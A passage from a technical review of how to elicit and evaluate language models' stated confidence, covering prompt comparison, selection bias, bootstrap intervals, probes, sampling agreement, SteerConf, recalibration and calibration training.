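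3. **Fix the answers.** Have the model answer each development question once, grade the answers, and show the same ones to every candidate prompt.
4. **Run the candidates**, including the plainest version as a baseline.
5. **Read the raw replies before the averages.** Look for missing scores, copied example scores, and wrong answers with high confidence.
6. **Revise one thing at a time** and run the questions again.
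7. **Test the winner once.** Choose the prompt and any recalibration rule, then run them on the test set next to the baseline.

A prompt that asks for several guesses is worth including in the comparison. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) tested prompts on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters that answered questions about medical images. It found that changing the confidence prompt didn't consistently improve calibration, except with variants that asked for several guesses.

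### One prompt, three revisions

In this invented example, a library uses a model to answer history questions, and its staff can check the 20% of answers with the lowest confidence. They have 600 labelled questions and use 300 for development. The model gets 210 of those 300 right, and its answers stay the same throughout.

Version 1 shows the question and answer, then adds "How confident are you? Example: Confidence: 90." Some replies have no number, and most of the others repeat the 90 from the example.

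Version 2 asks for "the probability that the answer is correct, from 0 to 100" and replaces the 90 with a placeholder. The scores vary more. The staff read the wrong answers with scores above 90 and find that many name the right person but give the wrong year.

Version 3 adds the instruction "Count the answer as incorrect if any name or date in it is wrong." This tells the model how the staff grade answers, and nearly correct answers get lower scores.

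Version 4 adds "Be careful not to be overconfident."

| Version | Parse rate | Distinct scores | Standard deviation, in points | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 4 | 3 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 11 | 9 | 0.63 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 13 | 12 | 0.69 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 14 | 13 | 0.68 | 0.05 |

Version 4 has by far the best ECE, but the staff choose version 3. They only need to know which answers to check, and the warning lowered the scores without improving their order. If the library later wanted to show the scores to readers, recalibration could lower them as well as the warning did.

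On the 300 test questions, version 3 has an AUROC of 0.66 and version 1 has 0.57. The test score of 0.66 should be reported for version 3, even though that version scored higher during development.

### When the answers change too

A new prompt can change the model's answers as well as its confidence scores, so a better ECE may only mean that the model answered more accurately. *Influences on LLM Calibration* (2025) plots calibration error against accuracy for many combinations of prompt, model and question set, and recommends judging a method across a range of accuracy levels.

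One way to hold the answers fixed is to supply them and have the model write only the score, as Kim and Kang did. This barely changes the scores. When models were given their own answers, confidence changed by at most 0.022 in any combination of model and questions.

A fuller test collects answers under both the old and new prompts, then has the model rate both sets of answers using each confidence request. If the new request gives a higher AUROC on the same answers, it has improved the confidence scores. If the AUROC rises only when the answers change, the new answers are easier to judge.

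Comparing prompts only on questions where both led to the same answer is simpler but less reliable. Models tend to answer easy questions consistently, so this leaves out many of the hard ones.

A fixed-answer test also can't fully predict how a prompt will behave when it asks for an answer and a confidence score together. The final test should use the prompt exactly as the system will use it, and report accuracy along with the confidence measures.

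### Why the winner looks better than it is

The best of several prompts on a small set of questions is partly the luckiest. Suppose $K$ prompts are equally good, with a true AUROC of $\theta$, and each measured value has an independent random error with standard deviation $\sigma$. The highest measured value will on average be

$$\theta+\sigma\,\kappa_K$$

where $\kappa_K$ is about 1.03 for four prompts and 1.77 for sixteen. With a true AUROC of 0.65 and an error of 0.05, which is realistic for about 100 questions, the best of four would seem to have 0.70 and the best of sixteen 0.74. In practice all the prompts face the same questions, so their errors overlap and the bias is smaller.

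Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this bias for accuracy. Qwen models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions, and a program kept each rewrite that scored better on a fixed set of questions. The final score on that set was 13 to 20 percentage points above the accuracy on 600 other questions when the set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points above when it had 256.

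The first rewrite often helped, because the starting instructions were only one sentence long. In the runs where the researchers scored every candidate on the other questions, only 4% to 39% of later rewrites were real improvements. A long series of small apparent gains is therefore suspicious.

Selecting a prompt with only a few labelled examples can give lower accuracy than the average prompt. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021) found about a 27% chance that selecting this way would lower accuracy by roughly 13% relative to that average. That result comes from older models, including GPT-3.

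The chosen prompt should be evaluated on a test set that wasn't used to choose it. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that this keeps the researcher's choice from biasing the result. The purpose isn't to stop the model from learning the questions, since trying out prompts doesn't train the model.

Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused questions removed the bias on average, but a single estimate was still off by about 6 points. The more elaborate method in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) evaluates the whole selection procedure on repeated splits of the questions and adjusts for the effect of selection.

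### Is the difference more than chance?

*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024) tested five simple prompts for predicting events. The best had a Brier score of 0.246 and the second best 0.252. Without an estimate of the random error, readers cannot tell whether the best prompt was really better.

A paired bootstrap interval estimates how much the measured difference between two prompts could vary by chance. From a test set of $n$ questions, researchers draw $n$ at random, allowing repeats, and calculate the difference between the two prompts on that sample. They repeat this a few thousand times. The interval covers the middle 95% of the differences, and if it excludes zero, chance is an unlikely explanation for the measured difference. Using the same questions for both prompts matters because an unusually hard sample then affects both.

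The interval for the difference in AUROC between prompts A and B would run from roughly 0.15 to 0.33, so 100 questions are enough to show that B ranks answers better, but they would rarely be enough to detect a difference of 0.03.

If questions come in related groups, the bootstrap should resample whole groups. In *When Calibration Depends on the Scoring Rule*, Rasmussen and Qin (2026) classified sentences from medical abstracts, so they resampled whole abstracts.

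ECE needs extra care in small samples, because random error tends to raise it. On 100 new questions, the share of correct answers would rarely be exactly 70%, so even prompt A's ECE would average about 0.04.

The number of comparisons matters too. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) compared 37 prompts with a plain request for a probability. They tested four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 100 questions about future events, and published their analysis plan in advance.

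The best prompt lowered the Brier score by 0.014, which would have looked significant (p ≈ 0.01) if it had been the only prompt tested. After a correction for the number of prompts, none was significantly better than the plain request and two were significantly worse. A warning against overconfidence had no effect on the average score.

### Automatic prompt search

A program can revise the prompt. According to *How Confident Is the First Token?* (2026), most automatic methods search only for accuracy and ignore calibration. In *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling* (2026), Fatahi Bayat, Aminnaseri and colleagues included both in their search.

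In one method, a model improves the prompt for another model. It receives a report on the current prompt's accuracy, average confidence, Brier score and recurring kinds of mistake, then writes a revision. After several rounds, the program picks the version with the best combination of task performance and Brier score on a development set. The researchers then test that version on unseen questions.

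The table shows the results on unseen questions when GPT-5 revised prompts for GPT-4.1. HotPotQA requires combining facts from several passages, and Formula involves financial calculations.

| Questions | Task score before | After | Brier score before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | 55.5 | 68.4 | 0.438 | 0.241 |
| LiveBench-Math | 58.1 | 70.5 | 0.347 | 0.174 |
| Formula | 72.3 | 84.0 | 0.272 | 0.129 |

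These are large gains. The Brier score also fell on all three sets when each of three other models acted as the reviser, and the smallest fall was from 0.272 to 0.262.

But better answers account for much of the improvement. A model that always reports 100% has a Brier score equal to its error rate. On HotPotQA, such a model's Brier score would have fallen from 0.445 to 0.316 through better answers alone, which is about two-thirds of the measured gain. Much of the revised HotPotQA prompt gives rules for answering, such as copying the shortest suitable phrase from the passage.

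Reporting 68.4% confidence for every HotPotQA answer would have given a Brier score of 0.216, better than the search's 0.241. On Formula, the search scored 0.129, slightly better than the 0.134 from a constant confidence. The study doesn't report AUROC, so it is unclear how much the new prompts helped the model give higher confidence to its right answers than to its wrong ones.

The researchers also gave confidence feedback to an existing search method, GEPA, which chose its final prompt mainly by task performance. With GPT-5 as the reviser, GEPA's Brier score fell from 0.410 to 0.296 on HotPotQA but by less than 0.03 on each of the other datasets.

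Automatic search makes selection bias easy to overlook because it can try many prompts with little effort. When Hu and Tang tested GEPA and another search program, MIPROv2, validation scores on 16 questions overstated the gains by up to 26 points for GEPA and up to 7 for MIPROv2.

Rasmussen and Qin used a program to test 29 prompts on 100 sentences and select one for calibration and another for accuracy. On 2,000 sentences, the prompt selected for calibration had the worse expected calibration error (ECE) for the model used in the search, 0.117 compared with 0.104. These figures measure token confidence, and a flaw in the early scoring program may have affected which prompts were selected. The order reversed when the researchers averaged the log probabilities of a label's tokens instead of adding them.

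The 100 sentences came from the test data. Rasmussen and Qin later switched to other data for development, but they point out that this couldn't make the test data unseen again for prompts they had already selected.

### What a study should disclose

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want every benchmark to report a calibration score next to its main result. Karmakar and Chatterjee and Kim and Kang have published more detailed checklists. A study that compares confidence prompts should combine their main points with an account of how it chose the winner:

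- the model version and settings, and the full text of each prompt, including examples and the chat template
- how many prompts the researchers tried, on how many questions, and which questions they kept for the final test
- the parse rate for each combination of model, prompt and question set, and the treatment of missing scores
- the rule for marking answers correct (requiring an exact match lowered accuracy by 0.106 on average in Kim and Kang's study)
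- where any supplied answer came from, and its exact wording
- accuracy, AUROC and ECE, with the method of grouping scores, and average confidence minus accuracy, which shows whether the model is overconfident
- the definition of any token confidence (two common definitions gave ECE values that differed by 0.149 on average in Karmakar and Chatterjee's study)
- paired intervals for the differences between prompts
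- results for at least two confidence requests that differ in scale and format
- the raw replies, so that others can score them again

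## How far can prompt design go, and when is something else needed?

Researchers disagree about how much a better confidence prompt can achieve. Some think models already have a usable estimate of whether they are right, and that the right prompt gets them to report it. Others think prompts mostly shift the confidence scores or spread them out, and add little information about which answers are right. AUROC is a good test of the two views because it doesn't change when a new prompt only shifts or stretches the scores.

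### The case for better requests

Supporters of the first view can point to large differences between prompts on the same model. Asking for several guesses helped in tests by Tian and colleagues and by Xiong and colleagues. Yang and colleagues' "combo" prompt lowered the ECE of large models to about 0.07. Some newer models do fairly well with a plain request. In Kale's test, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini had an ECE of 0.10 without web search.

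In *SteerConf*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2025) give an example in which the ranking improved too. They told GPT-3.5 to be very cautious and to give most of its answers low confidence. On a test of counting objects, the model had reported 100% confidence with the plain prompt but was right only about half the time. With the extra instruction, about 90% of the answers given 100% confidence were right, compared with about 10% of those given 10%. AUROC rose by 29%, so the instruction did more than lower the scores. This is one task and an old model, but it shows that a single sentence can sometimes bring out information that the plain prompt missed.

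### The case that prompts mostly move the scores

Zhang and colleagues ran regressions on 363 combinations of model, task and prompt. When the spread of stated scores was one standard deviation wider, their correlation with token confidence was 0.19 standard deviations higher, but their distance from it was 0.78 standard deviations greater. The mean and spread of the scores generally predicted the results better than the model's family, version or type did.

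They describe stated confidence as a "lossy channel" because when a model gives the same score for many levels of internal confidence, nobody can recover the differences from the score. That seems right, but the regression is weaker evidence about prompts than it looks. It compares stated confidence with token confidence, not with whether the answers were correct. Part of the mismatch is also nearly automatic, since scores that vary more will differ more from token confidence unless they follow it closely. And each model was tested with at most two main prompts, so most of the differences in the data come from models and tasks.

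Cacioli's results show that simply asking a model for its confidence can yield little useful information. On average, the seven small models gave scores of 95 or higher more than 90% of the time, and the lowest share for any model was 72.4%. Cacioli had registered a prediction of such high scores in advance, with a threshold of 60%.

Cacioli classified all seven models' scores as invalid, but AUROC is better evidence of whether the scores separate right answers from wrong ones, and theirs was slightly better than chance. The screening test counts any score of 50 or more as high confidence, and it fails a model if over 95% of its scores are on the same side of that cutoff. A model that gave 95 to every right answer and 60 to every wrong one would fail, although its AUROC would be perfect.

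The study describes the models' default behavior, and Cacioli says a richer prompt might do better. The scores also contained some information, since the average score across the seven models correlated at 0.50 with how easy the question was.

### Separate signals inside the model

Both views could be partly right if models hold information about their accuracy that they don't use when they write a confidence score. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for this information in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B using linear probes, which make predictions from a weighted sum of a model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text).

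They first had the models answer each question 50 times to measure how often the answers were right. They then fitted a probe to predict that rate from the activations at the end of a prompt that didn't mention confidence. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output correlated with the actual rate at 0.80. A second probe predicted the confidence the model stated when asked.

To compare the probes, they measured the cosine of the angle between the two sets of weights, $u$ and $v$:

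$$\cos\theta=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

A cosine of 1 means that the probes read the activations in the same direction, and 0 means that the directions are perpendicular. The cosine stayed below 0.04 in every layer. This suggests that a prompt can change how confident the model sounds without making it use more of its internal information about its accuracy.

The cosine alone doesn't prove that the two signals are unrelated. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, and two perpendicular probes can still give correlated predictions if the activations are correlated. Miao and Ungar also compared ten directions for each signal and found the two sets about as far apart as random sets.

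Miao and Ungar compared the direction in a model's activations that separates high from low confidence with the direction that separates high from low accuracy. When the prompt asked only for a rating, the cosine between the two reached +0.26. When it asked for a rating and a solution together, the cosine fell as low as −0.63. They attribute this reversal to the reasoning and call it "reasoning contamination". But the joint prompt asked for the rating first, and they took the activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. Something about the combined request must therefore be responsible. Asking for the rating in a separate call is worth testing, though a cosine doesn't show how much calibration would improve.

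The researchers also tried to correct the stated score directly. They used a probe to estimate how likely the model was to be right, and adjusted the activations during the rating until the stated confidence roughly matched that estimate. On mathematics problems, this lowered ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral, and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. Their method had an advantage in this comparison because it used labelled questions to set its targets and averaged 50 ratings per question. Someone with this much access could also skip the adjustment and use the probe's estimate as the confidence score.

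*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) found a similar gap in Gemma 3 4B. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, compared with 0.701 for the spread of probabilities over the first token of the reply and 0.619 to 0.837 for probes, depending on where they read the activations.

### Prompts and alternatives on one model

Bani-Harouni and colleagues compared many of the options on the same trivia questions with Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

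| Method | What it needs | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | Nothing extra | 0.346 | 0.586 |
| Reasoning first | A longer reply | 0.307 | 0.638 |
| Several guesses | A longer reply | 0.161 | 0.667 |
| Token confidence | Token probabilities | 0.316 | 0.780 |
| Agreement among samples | Several answers to each question | 0.113 | 0.821 |
| Probe | Labelled questions and the model's activations | 0.019 | 0.817 |
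| Training to state confidence | Labelled questions and seven days on one GPU | 0.023 | 0.859 |

The best prompt raised AUROC by 0.08, while every alternative to prompting raised it by at least 0.19. For this model, prompting therefore recovers only a modest part of the available information. Large current models may have less room for improvement, but there seems to be no equally complete comparison for them.

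### Agreement among repeated samples

Sampling agreement produces a confidence figure without asking the model for one. A program asks the same question several times with some randomness, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and uses the largest group's share as the confidence. If 16 of 20 answers name the same city, the confidence is 80%.

Sampling 20 answers takes about 20 times as much computation as sampling one. If the answers are long or free-form, sampling also requires a reliable way to tell whether two of them mean the same thing.

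Agreement between samples can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, which used 20 samples, found many such mistakes. Qwen3-VL-8B's average agreement was 94.3%, but only 60.5% of its answers were right. In the same study, agreement didn't always rank answers better than stated confidence did. On open questions, agreement had the higher AUROC for InternVL3-8B (0.764 vs. 0.614), but stated confidence did for Qwen3-VL-8B (0.710 vs. 0.643).

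### Combining several prompts

SteerConf also collects several answers, but it varies the tone of the request. It uses five prompts that tell the model to be very cautious, cautious, confident or very confident, or that leave the tone alone. Each reply contains an answer and a confidence score. The final confidence is

$$c=\mu\times\kappa_{\text{ans}}\times\frac{1}{1+\sigma/\mu}$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the five scores, $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, and $\kappa_{\text{ans}}$ is the share of replies that give the most common answer. Suppose the scores are 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0, and four of the five answers agree. The average is 0.80 and the standard deviation is 0.18, so the final confidence is 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.82 = 0.52. The idea is that a model with good grounds for its answer will keep to it, and to its score, whatever tone the prompt takes.

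The method uses five calls per question, so the fair comparison is with the plain prompt repeated five times. Zhou and colleagues made this comparison on five sets of questions, with step-by-step reasoning in every case.

| Method | GPT-3.5: ECE | GPT-3.5: AUROC | Llama 3 70B: ECE | Llama 3 70B: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reply | 0.250 | 0.564 | 0.122 | 0.565 |
| Same prompt five times | 0.187 | 0.730 | 0.139 | 0.652 |
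| Five SteerConf prompts | 0.117 | 0.754 | 0.075 | 0.745 |

For GPT-3.5, most of the improvement in ranking came from asking five times, and the change of tone added little. For Llama 3, the change of tone accounted for about half of the improvement. The change of tone clearly helped calibration in both models.

SteerConf multiplies the model's average confidence score by two factors that are never above 1, so it can lower the score but never raise it. This suits an overconfident model but could make a cautious one's calibration worse. That may be why SteerConf raised the expected calibration error (ECE) of Llama-3.1-8B from 0.149 to 0.463 when Miao and Ungar ran it on mathematics problems, although it helped the other two models they tested.

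Xu, Zhu and Gao (2026), in *DirEAG*, found another problem when they ran SteerConf on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and three sets of mathematics problems. SteerConf had a higher AUROC than agreement among five plain samples in all nine combinations, but its answers were less accurate in eight, by up to 17.5 percentage points. SteerConf converts the final confidence into a position between cautious and confident and takes the answer from the prompt at that position, even when another answer is more common. A simpler method based on average confidence used the same five replies and was 2 to 12 points more accurate. SteerConf's way of choosing answers may also inflate its AUROC, since a wrong answer that the other replies contradict is easy to flag. It would be safer to keep the most common answer and use SteerConf's formula only to score it.

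Xu and colleagues also tested whether their method needed the confidence numbers the model stated. The method learns a correction for each of the five prompts from labelled problems, combines the corrected scores, and then recalibrates the result. When they removed the stated numbers and only counted how many replies gave each answer, AUROC fell by at most 0.044, and it rose slightly in three of the nine combinations. Most of the useful information was in which answers the model repeated, and its stated confidence added little. This is some of the best evidence for the second view, because the test measures ranking against correct answers.

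### Recalibration on labelled data

The rule that recalibration fits to labelled answers can take several forms. A common one, Platt scaling, has two fitted numbers, $a$ and $b$:

$$c'=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},\qquad z=a+b\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

With $a=-0.625$ and $b=0.5$, a raw score of 95% becomes 70%, and 80% becomes 52%. The formula has no finite value for a score of exactly 0% or 100%, so the program first moves such scores slightly towards 50%. Isotonic regression is more flexible and fits a series of steps that never go down as the raw score rises. Histogram binning groups similar scores and replaces each score with the accuracy of its group.

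Most of the work is in labelling answers, since applying the rule afterwards takes almost none. If 200 labelled answers have the same score and 70% of them are right, the standard error of that accuracy estimate is about 3 percentage points.

*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* compared recalibration with better prompting on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. On open questions, simply asking the models for their confidence gave an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.419. Asking for several guesses reduced it to 0.356, while Platt scaling reduced it to 0.042 and isotonic regression to 0.035. When the study calculated ECE using groups with equal numbers of answers, recalibration reduced it only to about 0.10, which was still far lower than with any prompt.

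Platt scaling left AUROC unchanged because it kept the answers in the same order. A rule that uses only the score cannot separate answers with the same score. If score collapse has put nearly all the answers at 95%, recalibration can make average confidence match accuracy, but it does little to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

Separating those tied answers requires new information, such as repeated samples or token probabilities. The medical study added a measure of whether an answer was grounded in the image, and AUROC rose by an average of 5.3 points. Sampling the rating several times may also break some ties if the model's internal probabilities for the scores differ between questions.

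The fitted rule applies to one model, one prompt and one kind of question. Suppose 70% of the answers given 95% confidence are right, as the Platt rule above predicts. Someone then adds a call for caution to the prompt, and the model reports 80% for the same answers. They are still right 70% of the time, but the old rule would convert 80% to 52%. A new version of the model can also change what a score means, so the rule needs refitting after either change.

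A change in the type of question can do just as much damage to any method fitted on labelled data. The probe in Bani-Harouni and colleagues' comparison had an ECE of 0.019 on the kind of trivia question used to fit it, but 0.210 on medical exam questions and 0.482 on common-sense questions.

### Training with a scoring rule

Training can improve how well confidence scores rank correct answers above incorrect ones, as well as the overall level of the scores. Rewarding Doubt (Bani-Harouni et al.) does this with a logarithmic reward that favors honest reports of confidence. The reward applies only to the confidence, which the model writes after its answer is fixed, so the model can't gain by changing how it answers.

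Accuracy on the trivia questions stayed at 63%, while AUROC rose from 0.586 to 0.859. The model's confidence ratings therefore became much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This fits the first view, that a model has usable confidence, but the tested prompts had elicited much less of it. After training, a rating again takes only a few tokens.

Some of what the model learned was specific to trivia. On medical exam questions, ECE fell from 0.448 to 0.115 and AUROC rose from 0.508 to 0.665. On common-sense questions, AUROC rose from 0.543 to 0.639 but ECE didn't improve. The researchers tested only models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters. Its method had the best ECE on seven of eight combinations of model and benchmark, but not always the best AUROC. According to the paper, improving one of these measures can worsen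 the other.

The choice of training examples matters too. Cacioli trained Gemma 3 4B to state a confidence based on how many of ten sampled answers were correct. The first attempt used only questions for which the most common answer was right, so nearly every example had a high score. AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509. A second attempt, which was not part of the registered plan, added the other questions. AUROC rose to 0.774, but the model then reported almost only 5% or 95%, and its accuracy dropped from 57.2% to 49.7%.

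Both methods need labelled questions and access to the model's weights. Users who can't train a closed model can still combine prompts, sample repeated answers and recalibrate the scores.
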